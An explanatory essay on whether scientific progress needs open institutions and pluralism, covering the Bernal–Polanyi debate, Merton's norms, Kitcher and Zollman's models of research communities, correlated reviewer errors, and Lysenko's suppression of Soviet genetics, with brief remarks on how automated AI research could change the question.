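# Does scientific progress depend on open institutions and pluralism, and could advanced AI change that?

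## The claim that science needs freedom

Many scientists, philosophers and economists have held that science advances only where people may dissent, compete and check one another's work. They usually draw the political conclusion that a ruler who keeps control by silencing critics also silences the people who find mistakes, and that this leads to stagnation. In this argument, open institutions are the rules and bodies that let people publish, criticise, compete and replace those in charge without a ruler's permission. Pluralism is the presence of several independent centres of decision, such as funders, laboratories, schools of thought or states.

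The claim has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that science cannot flourish at all without political freedom. The weak version is that science can survive under a dictatorship but achieves less than the same people and money would have achieved elsewhere. The historical record contradicts the strong version. *Freedom and physics* (Physics Today, 2014) counts eight Nobel laureates in physics who both studied and did their prize-winning research in the Soviet Union. It concludes that physics can flourish without political freedom but will fall short of its potential where connections outweigh merit. This is the weak version, which is much harder to test because nobody can observe what Soviet physics would have achieved under another government.

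### The dispute over planned science

The modern argument took shape in Britain in the 1930s, largely as a reply to people who held the opposite view. In the summer of 1931, a Soviet delegation came to a congress on the history of science in London. J. D. Bernal, then a lecturer in crystallography at Cambridge, covered the congress for the Spectator in *Science and Society* (Bernal, 1931) and called it the most important meeting of ideas since the Russian Revolution. Over the next eight years he developed a case for putting science under conscious social direction, first in an essay and then, in January 1939, in a book with the same title as the essay.

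In *The Social Function of Science*, Bernal (1938) started from waste. He argued that hunger, war and most disease persisted because people clung to outdated political and economic systems, and no longer because they lacked the technical means to end them. He thought capitalism had helped early science by giving it a practical value, but that the full development of science in the service of humanity was "incompatible with the continuance of capitalism", since science implied unified and conscious control of the whole of social life. He believed a serious, well-funded drive could look for the causes of disease and unpleasant work and eliminate them, and he wrote that denying such research money was only one step removed from starving people.

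Bernal did not think he was asking scientists to obey. He described science as a working example of communism, in which people collaborate without a superior or a chosen leader: "Not orders, but advice, determine action." He also warned that if scientists were unaware of science's social role, other forces would take control of science and it would lose its spirit of free inquiry. But his essay gives no procedure for settling disagreements between a planning board and a researcher about what is worth studying.

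Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist working in Manchester, made that case the centre of his reply. Fehér's *Science and Liberalism* traces Polanyi's hostility to planning partly to a 1935 journey through the Soviet Union, where the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin told him that the distinction between pure and applied science was only a product of the inner conflicts of capitalism. Polanyi rested his whole defence on that distinction. In his account, applied science serves practical purposes that come from outside it, so outsiders can direct it and judge it by cost and profit without doing harm. Pure science advances by steps that nobody, including scientists, can foresee, so a committee that assigned problems could assign only routine extensions of existing knowledge. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he later wrote in his essay *The Republic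 of Science* (1962).

Modern universities cannot survive without public money, and Polanyi wanted the state to keep providing it. His model was the law court, where a king appoints and pays the judges but does not decide their cases. He thought the state should likewise fund science but leave its governance to scientific opinion.

In 1940 the Oxford zoologist John Baker wrote to 49 scientists proposing a society for the defence of pure and free science, and early the next year he, Polanyi and the botanist Arthur Tansley drafted its principles. Society for Freedom in Science (1953) printed five of them in a pamphlet. One was that science can flourish only when research and publication proceed in an atmosphere of freedom, which is nearly the strong version of the claim. Others were that universities should control their own appointments and the public funds they receive for science, and that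 university researchers should choose their own problems, though the Society accepted that some problems need controlled teamwork.

The pamphlet is a partisan history in which one British scientific body after another gives in to Marxist propaganda, but its account of how opinion turned is revealing. Early in the war, the journal *Nature* refused to print the Society's aims. By December 1945, the Society's speakers met almost no opposition at a meeting of the British Association, then the main public forum of British science. The Society attributed much of this to a general revulsion against communism, which later deepened with news of the Soviet campaign against genetics under the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. British scientists changed sides in good part because the politics around them had changed, so their change of mind is weak evidence that Polanyi was right.

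Polanyi's argument also had gaps. He assumed a gulf between pure and applied science and supported it only with examples, as Fehér points out, and Merton had shown that military and commercial problems contributed even to Newton's theory of gravitation. Polanyi also compared scientists to people assembling a jigsaw puzzle together, an idea he developed further in the 1962 essay. Fehér objects that the comparison, if it holds, shows only that central direction is unnecessary, not that it is harmful. Fehér finds most of Polanyi's arguments convincing only against deliberate state intervention. They are much weaker against the looser influence of a society's needs on what its scientists study.

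Events then settled one part of the quarrel by showing that how much a government pays for science does not determine how far it directs it. To most scientists in 1939, Bernal's book had "almost a subversive quality", according to *Science, Government, and Information*. Yet by 1960 the United States, with its elections and self-governing universities, was funding science on a scale that Bernal would have welcomed. Its government was spending over eight billion dollars a year on research and development, about a tenth of the federal budget.

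### Merton's norms and Popper's open society

The American sociologist Robert Merton asked what scientists must be able to expect of one another to produce reliable knowledge. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), he inferred four norms from what scientists praise and what makes them indignant.

He called the first of them universalism. It requires scientists to judge a claim by its agreement with observation and confirmed knowledge, and to ignore the race, nationality, religion or class of whoever makes it. Merton remarked that a Nuremberg decree cannot invalidate the Haber process, the industrial method for making ammonia named after a chemist of Jewish descent. The norm also requires that scientific careers be open to anyone with talent. Merton's example of this is surprising because a king upheld the norm against scientists. When the Royal Society of London wanted to keep out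 John Graunt, a tradesman who had pioneered the study of population statistics, King Charles II told its members to admit him.

By "communism" Merton meant common ownership of findings. A discoverer keeps no property in a discovery except recognition, and can earn recognition only by publishing. Secrecy therefore breaks the norm, and scientists have had mixed feelings about Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. Disinterestedness is easier to misread, because Merton did not mean that scientists are unselfish. He found no satisfactory evidence that they are more honest than other people. He thought that they behave as if they were because expert colleagues can check their results, so that cheating seldom pays. (He also wrote of the "virtual absence of fraud" in science, which few people would write today.)

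Organised scepticism, the remaining norm, requires scientists to suspend judgement and to examine every belief by evidence and logic, including beliefs that a church, party or state treats as sacred. This norm brings science into conflict with those in power. Merton observed that rulers may resent scepticism even when no particular finding threatens them, because they vaguely fear that it will upset the distribution of power.

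Merton was more careful about democracy than many who cite him. He offered it as a "provisional assumption" that a democratic order that shares the norms of science gives science the opportunity to develop, then immediately listed absolute monarchs and princes who had paid for academies. A footnote quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of American democracy, who doubted that the passion for science would grow as easily among democratic peoples as among aristocratic ones. Merton responded to this difficulty by asking about the ratio of scientific achievement to scientific potential, which is the right quantity for the weak version of the claim, but he did not try to estimate it.

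The philosopher of science Karl Popper wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in New Zealand after the Nazis seized his native Austria, and he regarded the book as part of his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. In the encyclopedia's summary, a closed society has a rigid class order, conformity to tribal customs and uncritical deference to authority, while an open society leaves individuals free and responsible for their own judgements.

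Idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016) reproduces a passage in which Popper denies that objectivity comes from individual scientists trying to be objective. He attributes it to the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists". A scientist may be completely certain of a theory, but competitors will take it as a challenge and attack it, and all of them accept as arbiter an experience that anyone who takes the trouble can repeat. If Popper was right, the freedom to criticize rivals keeps biased researchers from doing much harm, and researchers' own fair-mindedness is a poor substitute for it.

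Economists and political scientists have since used the name "Popper hypothesis" for the claim that democracies innovate more than autocracies. That claim goes well beyond the passage, because Popper described relations among scientists, and physicists might still criticise one another in a country that jails its journalists.

### Six conditions that people run together

"Freedom" in this debate can mean at least six things. They tend to occur together, at least in part. The V-Dem project, which asks country experts to score political institutions, rates both liberal democracy and academic freedom from 0 to 1. Across 103 countries in 2022, the two scores had a correlation of 0.89. But there are many exceptions, and a study that measures one of the six may show little about the others.

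Electoral democracy, in which citizens can vote a government out, does not guarantee free universities. In 2022, Japan scored 0.74 for liberal democracy but only 0.58 for academic freedom, while Nigeria scored 0.32 for liberal democracy and 0.93 for academic freedom.

Levy (2026), in *Academic Freedom*, describes a broad consensus that academic freedom entitles scholars to research, study and teach by their own professional judgement, bound by their discipline's standards of method but not by any orthodoxy about conclusions. Academic freedom as an explicit system dates from nineteenth-century Germany, where monarchs rather than voters chose the governments.

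Institutional autonomy is the ability of universities and research bodies to govern themselves without undue outside interference. Levy treats the self-government of academic units as part of academic freedom, but a university can have autonomy without academic freedom, since it may impose a doctrine on its own members. Autonomy is also some seven centuries older than the modern idea of academic freedom. In the 1150s, an age without electoral democracy, the emperor Frederick Barbarossa granted the scholars of Bologna safe travel and protected their claim to answer to internal or clerical tribunals instead of the city's courts.

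When science has a plurality of funders and methods, a researcher turned down by one funder can try another, and researchers can keep pursuing rival approaches. A democracy can lose much of this plurality for a time. Britain, for example, kept its Parliament during the Second World War, but according to the Society for Freedom in Science, the demands of war drew most scientists into directly practical work.

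Open publication can fail in a democracy for commercial reasons. Merton quoted an 1897 American court decision, in a case against the Bell telephone company, that someone who makes an invention "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public". By contrast, researchers in one-party China and their foreign partners publicly announced in March 2012 that the Daya Bay experiment had measured a long-sought property of neutrinos.

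Competition between states depends more on a country's surroundings than on its form of government, so rivalry for prestige can bring scientists patrons even where rulers don't answer to an electorate. According to Merton, Peter the Great, an autocrat, founded the St Petersburg Academy of Sciences to refute the view that Russians were barbarians. Louis XIV already had an academy in Paris, and Frederick I had endowed one in Berlin.

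### Five channels from institutions to research

A change in one of these conditions, such as a government taking over all university appointments, could affect research in five ways. First, it could change how many people do research, because some emigrate, lose their posts or never enter the profession. Second, it could change how productive each researcher is, if they can no longer choose their problems or collaborators. Third, it could close whole fields. Fourth, it could slow error correction, the process by which people notice, challenge and replace false beliefs. Andre Geim, who took his doctorate in the Soviet Union in 1987 and later won a Nobel Prize, recalled in a memoir quoted in Physics Today that by then the accepted way for a Soviet experimentalist to become famous was to confirm an eminent Soviet theoretician's theory. Fifth, it could affect whether anybody uses the results.

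| Channel | What would support the claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Scientists leave or lose their posts after a crackdown, and the country fails to replace them | A closed state trains and keeps as many as open states of similar income |
| Productivity of each | The same people do less or poorer work once controls tighten, while colleagues outside the controls keep their pace | Output per head holds steady, or falls only as far as budgets do |
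| Open fields | Subjects close to official doctrine wither while others survive | A closed state covers the full range, or elected governments shut as many fields |
| Speed of error correction | False results last for years after scientists abroad have refuted them | Closed laboratories drop false results just as fast, for instance because a machine fails |
| Use of results | Discoveries lie idle at home while firms and hospitals abroad adopt them | A closed state applies what its scientists find as quickly as open ones do |

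These channels need not all favor the same system. Much of Bernal's complaint was about how knowledge was used. He believed that capitalist countries knew how to end hunger but failed to apply that knowledge, and Merton agreed that a patent often gives its owner the right to leave an invention unused. A planned economy might therefore apply its discoveries faster but find its mistakes more slowly. A single national total of papers or patents would not show both effects.

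Another difficulty is that comparing democracies with autocracies also means comparing rich countries with poor ones. According to Physics Today, the fifty richest countries by income per head are all democracies except for a few oil states. Harm to schooling takes years to show up in research, too. Nazi rule lasted twelve years, barely long enough for a pupil who entered high school in 1933 to finish a doctorate, so most of any such harm would have appeared only after the regime fell. The most informative evidence comes from natural experiments, historical events that changed conditions for some researchers and not for others, so that the two groups can be compared.

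Artificial intelligence reopens the question because Bernal, Polanyi, Merton and Popper all assumed that people do the research. An automated research system is an AI system that does substantial parts of that work, from proposing hypotheses to running experiments and writing up results. If such systems come to do most research, the freedom of human researchers may matter less to progress, and a ruler may lose less by taking that freedom away.

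## How independent researchers find and correct errors

Polanyi's case against planned science rested on an account of how thousands of scientists coordinate their work without taking orders. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) judged whether people were coordinating by whether they would produce less in total if separated. Women shelling peas would shell just as many if each sat in her own room. Isolated scientists would carry on for a while with the problems they already had, but those would soon run out and science would come to a standstill. Polanyi concluded that scientists coordinate by reading one another's published results and adjusting their own plans.

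### One puzzle in full view

Polanyi's illustration was a very large jigsaw puzzle that a group of helpers must finish as fast as possible. If they work separately on equal shares of the pieces, few of the pieces in any share will fit together. If each works separately on a copy of the whole puzzle, the group will do hardly better than its best member would alone. Polanyi's solution was to let everybody work on one puzzle in sight of the others. Whenever someone fits a piece, the others look for the next step that has become possible, and whoever sees it first takes it. He argued that a manager who directed every move would reduce the group's effectiveness to that of one person.

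Researchers often discover a false result by trying to build on it, just as helpers working on a puzzle discover a misplaced piece when the next pieces do not fit. No one has to appoint an inspector to find these errors. But the helpers must be able to see the finished part of the puzzle and be free to remove pieces.

Polanyi thought that no central office could replace this arrangement, because no office could hold the necessary knowledge. A single scientist understands only a tiny fraction of science well. But most scientists can also judge work in neighboring fields, and these overlapping competences form chains that run from astronomy to medicine. The chains allow referees and appointment committees to reach roughly common standards, although nobody surveys the whole of science. Polanyi called the result scientific opinion. Each scientist checks a few fragments of it personally and accepts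 the rest at second hand.

The shared opinion of scientists carries a great deal of authority in this system. It determines who gets a university post and what the journals print, and scientists reject work that seems implausible given current knowledge. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving up as much as a hundred electron volts to a metal wire. If true, this would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of atomic fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, yet none of them believed the result or thought the experiments worth repeating, and he judged that they had missed nothing by ignoring it. But scientists also give their highest honours to people who overturn an accepted view. Planck's quantum theory took eleven years to win final acceptance, but some thirty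 years later his standing was approaching Newton's.

Polanyi admitted that scientific opinion is sometimes wrong and then discourages or suppresses original work for a time. He accepted the risk because he thought cranks would otherwise swamp the journals. In his account, the authority of scientific opinion differs from political control because scientists hold it over each other, with nobody above them.

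Polanyi's evidence that central coordination fails is weaker than he believed. In 1945 the committee that distributed British university grants asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects, so that universities could fill the gaps. The Society's committees produced vague lists, and the universities ignored them. Polanyi held the chair of physical chemistry at Manchester, and nobody there told him that the Society wanted a strong school of analytical chemistry. He concluded that the most competent body in the country had proved central direction useless. But the Society could only recommend, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if the universities had followed its advice. He had a better example of how hard it is to predict the uses of a theory. In January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded, a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell for technical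 uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one.

Polanyi also claimed that scientists who choose their own problems achieve the most efficient organisation possible, provided that each makes the best contribution he can. He gave little reason to think they would spread out over rival approaches to the same problem instead of crowding into whichever one looked best.

### Dividing researchers between rival methods

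A community can crowd in this way even when every member reasons well. Kitcher (1990) illustrated this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* with the eighteenth-century dispute between the phlogiston theory of burning and Lavoisier's new chemistry. In his hypothetical case, an experiment by Lavoisier at noon on 23 April 1787 lowers the support for phlogiston from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist simply follows the evidence, the whole profession changes sides as soon as the news arrives, and nobody is left working on a theory that is almost as likely to be true as its rival. This community lacks what Kitcher called the division of cognitive labour, the spread of researchers across rival theories or methods. He thought geology was better off because Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that the necessary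 forces would be impossibly large.

To analyse the problem, Kitcher imagined a philosopher-monarch dividing a fixed number of researchers between two methods. Each method has a return function, which gives its probability of success for a given number of researchers. The probability is zero when nobody works on the method, rises as people join, and levels off towards a ceiling, because an unworkable method will fail however many people join.

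Suppose 100 researchers can each choose between two methods. Method A succeeds with probability 0.6n/(n + 10) when n people use it, and method B with probability 0.3m/(m + 10) when m people use it. With equal numbers of people, A is twice as likely to succeed as B. If all 100 therefore choose A, they succeed with probability 60/110, or about 0.55. The last 30 add only 0.02 to that probability.

Now suppose that the researchers want credit, and that everyone who used a successful method gets an equal share of the credit for it. Someone on A can expect 0.6/(n + 10) of a prize and someone on B can expect 0.3/(m + 10). With everybody on A, each person's expected share is 0.0055, while the first person to move to B can expect 0.027, which is five times as much. People keep moving until nobody can gain by it. That happens with 70 on A and 30 on B, where everyone's expected share is 0.0075. Method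 A then succeeds with probability 0.525 and method B with probability 0.225. If the two succeed or fail independently of each other, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.475 × 0.775), or about 0.63. (Kitcher assumed, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods never both succeed. The figure would then be 0.75.)

| How the researchers are distributed | On A | On B | Chance that at least one method succeeds |
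|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Researchers share credit and know the odds | 70 | 30 | 0.63 |
| A planner knows the odds and picks the best split | 67 | 33 | 0.63 |
| Researchers share credit but all think B has A's odds and A has B's | 30 | 70 | 0.59 |
| A planner wrongly puts everyone on B | 0 | 100 | 0.27 |

Kitcher liked the result that researchers who chase prizes can serve the community better than those who care only about the truth. The lower rows of the table matter more for politics. When researchers share credit, they succeed with probability 0.59 even if they all have the merits of the two methods exactly backwards, because competition for credit keeps 30 of them on the method they wrongly think is worse. A planner who makes the same mistake and assigns the whole workforce based on it succeeds with probability only 0.27.

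Dividing researchers this way does not require political liberty. A well-informed planner could put 70 people on A and 30 on B by decree, and an ignorant but cautious one could fund two rival teams. The model therefore supports diversity of effort, but it supports freedom only if rulers are worse than free researchers at maintaining that diversity. That seems likely, since a planner who hedges must keep funding work he expects to fail, and a ruler who has publicly endorsed one theory may not want to fund its critics. But this is a claim about how rulers behave, and we can test it only against the historical record.

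Letting researchers choose their own methods does not guarantee a good spread across methods. Kitcher considered methods that have little chance of success until enough people work on them. A single researcher who leaves the favourite method for one of these gains nothing, so everybody may stay where they are. He suggested that laboratory heads could solve this by moving whole groups at once, which he called "a certain amount of local autocracy".

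The researchers in his model also know each method's chance of success in advance, an assumption he defended as an idealisation. Michael Weisberg's research summary *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes an alternative that he developed partly as a criticism of such models. It treats research approaches as points on a landscape, where some points give better results than others. Scientists do not know the landscape at the start and have to explore it.

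### How much researchers should tell one another

Once researchers have to learn which method is better, they depend on each other's results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that sharing all of these results can make a community less reliable. The computer simulations in Zollman (2007) use a model that two economists first proposed, in which each agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. For example, the agents might be doctors choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with some degree of belief that the new treatment is better. In every round, she gives her patients the treatment she currently thinks is best, then uses the rules of probability to update her belief from her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.

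The danger is that doctors give up on the new treatment too early. Patients who receive the old treatment provide no evidence about the new one, so if a run of bad luck persuades every doctor to abandon it, the community won't discover its mistake.

A simpler case with invented numbers shows why it can help to know less. Suppose the old treatment cures half of all patients and the new one cures 60 per cent. Five doctors each try the new treatment on ten patients, and they drop it if fewer than half recover.

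If the five doctors pool their fifty results and decide on the total, there is about a 6 per cent chance that fewer than 25 patients have recovered, in which case all five drop the better treatment. If each doctor looks only at her own ten patients, she has about a 17 per cent chance of dropping it, but all five drop it only about once in 8,000 times. Otherwise, at least one doctor keeps using it, and her results can eventually persuade the others to return to it, provided that they hear of them. Working separately does delay agreement, because there is a 60 per cent chance that at least one of the five starts out on the worse treatment.

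Zollman found the same trade-off in simulated networks where agents see some of their colleagues' results. In some conditions, communities whose members knew less about each other's results were more likely to reach the correct conclusion, but took longer.

*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) adds a historical case, the search for the cause of stomach ulcers. Some early researchers suspected bacteria. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer reported finding no bacteria in biopsies from more than a thousand patients, and most of the field turned to stomach acid instead. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the bacterial explanation in the early 1980s, and it proved right for most ulcers. One misleading result could stop a line of research for so long because Palmer's study was large and everyone could read it.

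Limited communication can stop a community from settling too soon, and so can stubbornness. Zollman found that agents who start with extreme beliefs keep a rival theory alive because they need a lot of contrary evidence before they give it up. But combining the two remedies fails, because agents who are both stubborn and poorly informed go on disagreeing indefinitely. Communities benefit from "transient diversity", which is disagreement that lasts long enough to test the alternatives properly and then ends.

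*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) reran these simulations with other settings and found that sparse communication helped only in a narrow range of cases, where the problem was hard because there were few researchers, small experiments or two options that were almost equally good. With more researchers or more data in each round, a misleading run of results became so unlikely that full communication did no harm and was faster. A real community seldom knows which of these situations it is in, so the model is not a good reason to restrict the flow of results.

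The more general finding, that diversity helps groups solve problems, has held up better. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes several mechanisms that seem to work the same way, including people's reluctance to change habits, errors in passing on information, and sparse social networks. All of them either widen the range of solutions a group tries or slow the spread of the current favourite. Philosophers still disagree about how much this explains. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* treats as an open question whether diversity is the decisive factor in how efficiently a community works.

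Zollman's result does not justify censorship. His agents may hear from only a few colleagues, but each still chooses her own treatment. A censor usually restricts what people hear to make them all choose the same thing, which removes the diversity that made limited communication useful.

### Checkers who miss the same errors

The five doctors who keep their results to themselves are safe because each one's bad luck is independent of the others'. Peer review, replication and every other arrangement in which several people check one piece of work depend on the same condition. When it holds, mediocre checkers can be very reliable together. If five checkers each miss 30 per cent of errors, and their misses are independent, the probability that all five miss a given error is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent.

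Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, perhaps because they learned the same technique from the same teacher. Fifteen per cent of errors then fall in the blind spot, and all five checkers miss them. They rarely all miss the same error outside it, so the chance that an error gets past all five is about 15 per cent, some sixty times higher than before. If all of the misses come from the shared blind spot, the chance is 30 per cent, and the other four checkers catch nothing that the first one misses.

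| Source of the checkers' misses | Each checker misses | All five miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 0.24% |
| Half from a shared blind spot | 30% | about 15% |
| All from a shared blind spot | 30% | 30% |

A correlated error is a mistake that several checkers make for the same reason, and adding more checkers of the same kind does not remove it. In the middle case, a hundred checkers would still let through 15 per cent of errors. Adding one outsider who also misses 30 per cent of errors, but does not share their blind spot, would cut the figure to about 4.5 per cent. The number of reviewers, journals or laboratories in a country is therefore a poor measure of how well its science corrects itself. A government can pay for fifty institutes and get little more checking than from one if all fifty draw on the same school or know which conclusion the ministry expects.

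The arithmetic is also a problem for Polanyi, who relied on overlapping neighbourhoods of specialists, each endorsing the others' judgements at second hand. Such a chain passes on errors as efficiently as sound judgements, and a scientist at the far end has no independent view to check them against. Popper relied on rival scientists, but they can attack only the assumptions they do not share. The physicists who ignored Rayleigh all reasoned from the same picture of the atom. They were right in that case, but they would have ignored a true result that conflicted with that picture too. AI systems that learn from the same data can similarly share blind spots.

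So even a free community of researchers needs a supply of people who think differently, and it has to let them in.

### What happens when an eminent scientist dies

Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* From a list of 12,935 elite life scientists working in the United States, they identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. About four in ten died suddenly, which matters because scientists who know they are dying could choose their successors.

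For each of these scientists, the researchers identified the narrow subfields in which he or she had led work in the last five years of life. They used an algorithm that compares articles' titles, abstracts and subject keywords, so a subfield could include people who had never met the star or cited the star's papers. For example, Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, had published an article in *Science* in 1998 on how yeast forms spores, and the 72 articles closest to it made up one subfield. For comparison, the researchers used articles from the same journal and year by eminent scientists of similar age who were still alive, which gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 that had not. The two groups had followed similar paths until the death, so a difference that appeared afterwards was probably due to the death.

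After a death, the number of articles by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Within five years, this increase fully offset the co-authors' decline. The increase was largest among the most influential work. By the study's estimates, the number of articles in the top 1 per cent by later citations rose by nearly 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not increase.

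Most of the additional authors were outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive. They worked on its central questions, but drew on more recent science and tended not to cite the star. They generally did not refute earlier work, and Azoulay and colleagues found that the new articles moved their subfields in a new direction without radically disrupting them.

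Few of the stars held positions that would have let them block outsiders' grants or papers. Only three of the 452 had sat on a grant panel of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, in the five years before their death, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think it more likely that outsiders did not want to challenge a dominant figure. The increase after a death was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially eminent scientist. It also tended to be smaller where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels or held a large share of the subfield's funding, although these comparisons are statistically weaker and cannot establish a cause.

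The United States in those decades had elections, competing universities and a free scientific press, yet eminent scientists still discouraged rival ideas in their own subfields. Political freedom therefore does not guarantee the open competition that Popper and Merton described. But Planck's remark exaggerates the problem. Nobody had forbidden the outsiders to publish, and they were active elsewhere. Their total output did not rise when they entered a dead scientist's subfield, so at least part of that subfield's gain came at the expense of other subfields. For this reason, Azoulay and colleagues decline to say whether less gatekeeping would make society better off. They note that a strong leader may help a young field build on shared methods, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage people to take risks.

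How much a gatekeeper controls also matters. These subfields were small. The typical star was active in four of them, and half of all pairs of subfields with the same star had no articles in common. An outsider discouraged by one eminent scientist could take the same idea to a neighbouring subfield, or wait. The result may not carry over to sciences that depend on a few very expensive machines, where whoever controls access to them can keep outsiders away even after the leader has died.

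## Soviet genetics and Soviet physics under one regime

The star biologists whom Azoulay and colleagues studied could discourage their rivals, but the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko could also send the police after his. He used the power of the state against genetics from the late 1930s until 1964, while Soviet physicists built nuclear weapons and helped put the first satellite into orbit. Both sciences had the same government, secret police and official philosophy, so tyranny alone cannot explain why genetics nearly died while physics flourished.

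### Lysenko's rise

Soviet genetics started from a strong position. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how the government courted the field in the 1920s because it wanted help with agriculture. The leading Soviet geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, travelled to about fifty countries and built a unique collection of seeds for breeding. In 1929 he became president of the new Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences. Foreign geneticists came to work in Soviet laboratories, and in February 1930 Vavilov wrote to a colleague in America that research conditions were improving all the time.

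Lysenko came from a Ukrainian peasant family and made his name with vernalisation. Winter wheat needs a spell of cold before it will flower, so farmers sow it in autumn and risk losing it to hard frosts. Lysenko chilled the seed first and sowed it in spring. The effect is real, and researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had studied it before him without finding that it raised yields. Lysenko claimed that it would raise them greatly, and that it changed the plant's heredity, so that a breeder could "retrain" one kind of wheat into another.

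Geneticists already knew that this second claim was false. Chilling affects only the treated plant, and its offspring need chilling too. But a careless experiment can suggest otherwise. If a sack of winter wheat contains a few stray grains of a spring variety, only those will ripen after a spring sowing, and within a few seasons the whole stock will seem to have turned into spring wheat. To rule this out, an experimenter needs pure strains, untreated plants for comparison and enough plants for the results to be statistically meaningful. Lysenko rejected statistics altogether. He and Isai Prezent, who led a society of Marxist biologists, went on to deny that genes exist.

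His promise of bigger harvests took longer to fail because yields vary so much with weather and soil. If a treatment does nothing and 1,000 farms each compare a treated field with an untreated one, about 500 will harvest more from the treated field by luck. If the others keep quiet because a bad report could look like sabotage, the ministry hears of about 500 successes and no failures.

Officials also badly wanted to believe Lysenko. Stalin's forced collectivisation had thrown agriculture into crisis, and Lysenko offered new varieties in two or three years instead of the geneticists' four or five. In 1929 several leading plant scientists called vernalisation promising but advised thorough tests before wide use. The authorities ordered farms to use it in 1931. Vavilov himself helped Lysenko in good faith when the commissar for agriculture asked him to.

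By 1935 farms had found that the technique was very laborious and sometimes reduced germination. Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin as he prepared his purges. Vavilov lost the presidency of the agricultural academy that year. The state later shot his successor and two of the successor's deputies, and Lysenko took the post in 1938. In 1939 Lysenko and Prezent complained to the head of the government that Vavilov was trying to make it look as if the Soviet Union persecuted science. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in January 1943. By Borinskaya and colleagues' count, at least ten other leading researchers at his plant institute were shot or died in prison, and twelve more spent years in prison or exile.

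### The session of August 1948

After the war the geneticists regained some influence. The Academy of Sciences, which was separate from Lysenko's academy and more prestigious, elected the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin against Lysenko's wishes and planned an institute for him. Biologists criticised Lysenko openly at conferences in Moscow. In April 1948 even Yuri Zhdanov, the head of the Communist Party's science section, told a meeting of propagandists that Lysenko had done direct damage by suppressing other approaches.

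Historians disagree about how close Lysenko came to losing. Kojevnikov (2020), in *Games of Stalinist Democracy*, treats the affair as part of a wider campaign in which the party invited scholars to hold public disputes modeled on the rituals of its own meetings. These disputes had fixed rules but often no predetermined result, and rival groups of scholars competed to put their quarrels in political terms and win over a powerful referee. In Kojevnikov's account, Lysenko had almost lost one round when he started another by appealing over Zhdanov's head. Borinskaya and colleagues think he was bound to win. They cite a letter of October 1947 in which Stalin told Lysenko that his school's theory was the only scientific one in biology. The letter is good evidence of what Stalin thought. But Zhdanov would hardly have given his lecture six months later if he had known Stalin had decided the matter,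 so the dispute may well have looked open to people below Stalin.

Stalin himself edited Lysenko's speech before the agricultural academy met on 31 July 1948. About 700 people attended. Of 56 speakers, only eight defended genetics or the freedom to discuss it, and most of the others denounced genetics. In his closing remarks, Lysenko revealed that the party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report. Three of the eight recanted immediately, and four did later. Only Joseph Rapoport, who had told the session that biology was about to discover the nature of the gene, refused to admit any mistake. The party expelled him, and he could not return to science for about ten years.

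Within weeks the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's doctrine. Officials withdrew and destroyed textbooks, and laboratories lost their stocks of mutant strains, which had taken years to build up. Prezent took charge of biology at Moscow University.

Some breeders survived by pretending to agree with Lysenko. Pavel Lukyanenko, a former student of Vavilov, had used genetic methods to produce a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. At the session he attributed his success to Lysenko's school. This allowed useful work to continue, but it also gave Lysenko credit for results that should have counted against him.

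### What the ban cost

The best-documented count of dismissals is 127 teachers, 66 of them professors, who lost their posts in autumn 1948. It comes from Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics. He put the total number of people dismissed, demoted or removed from leading positions at several thousand. Writers often repeat the larger figure as if it referred only to biologists in prison or out of work. Nobody has an exact count of the geneticists and agronomists shot in the purges of 1936 to 1938. Twelve of the agricultural academy's 52 members died that way, but in those years the police also killed many people who had nothing to do with genetics.

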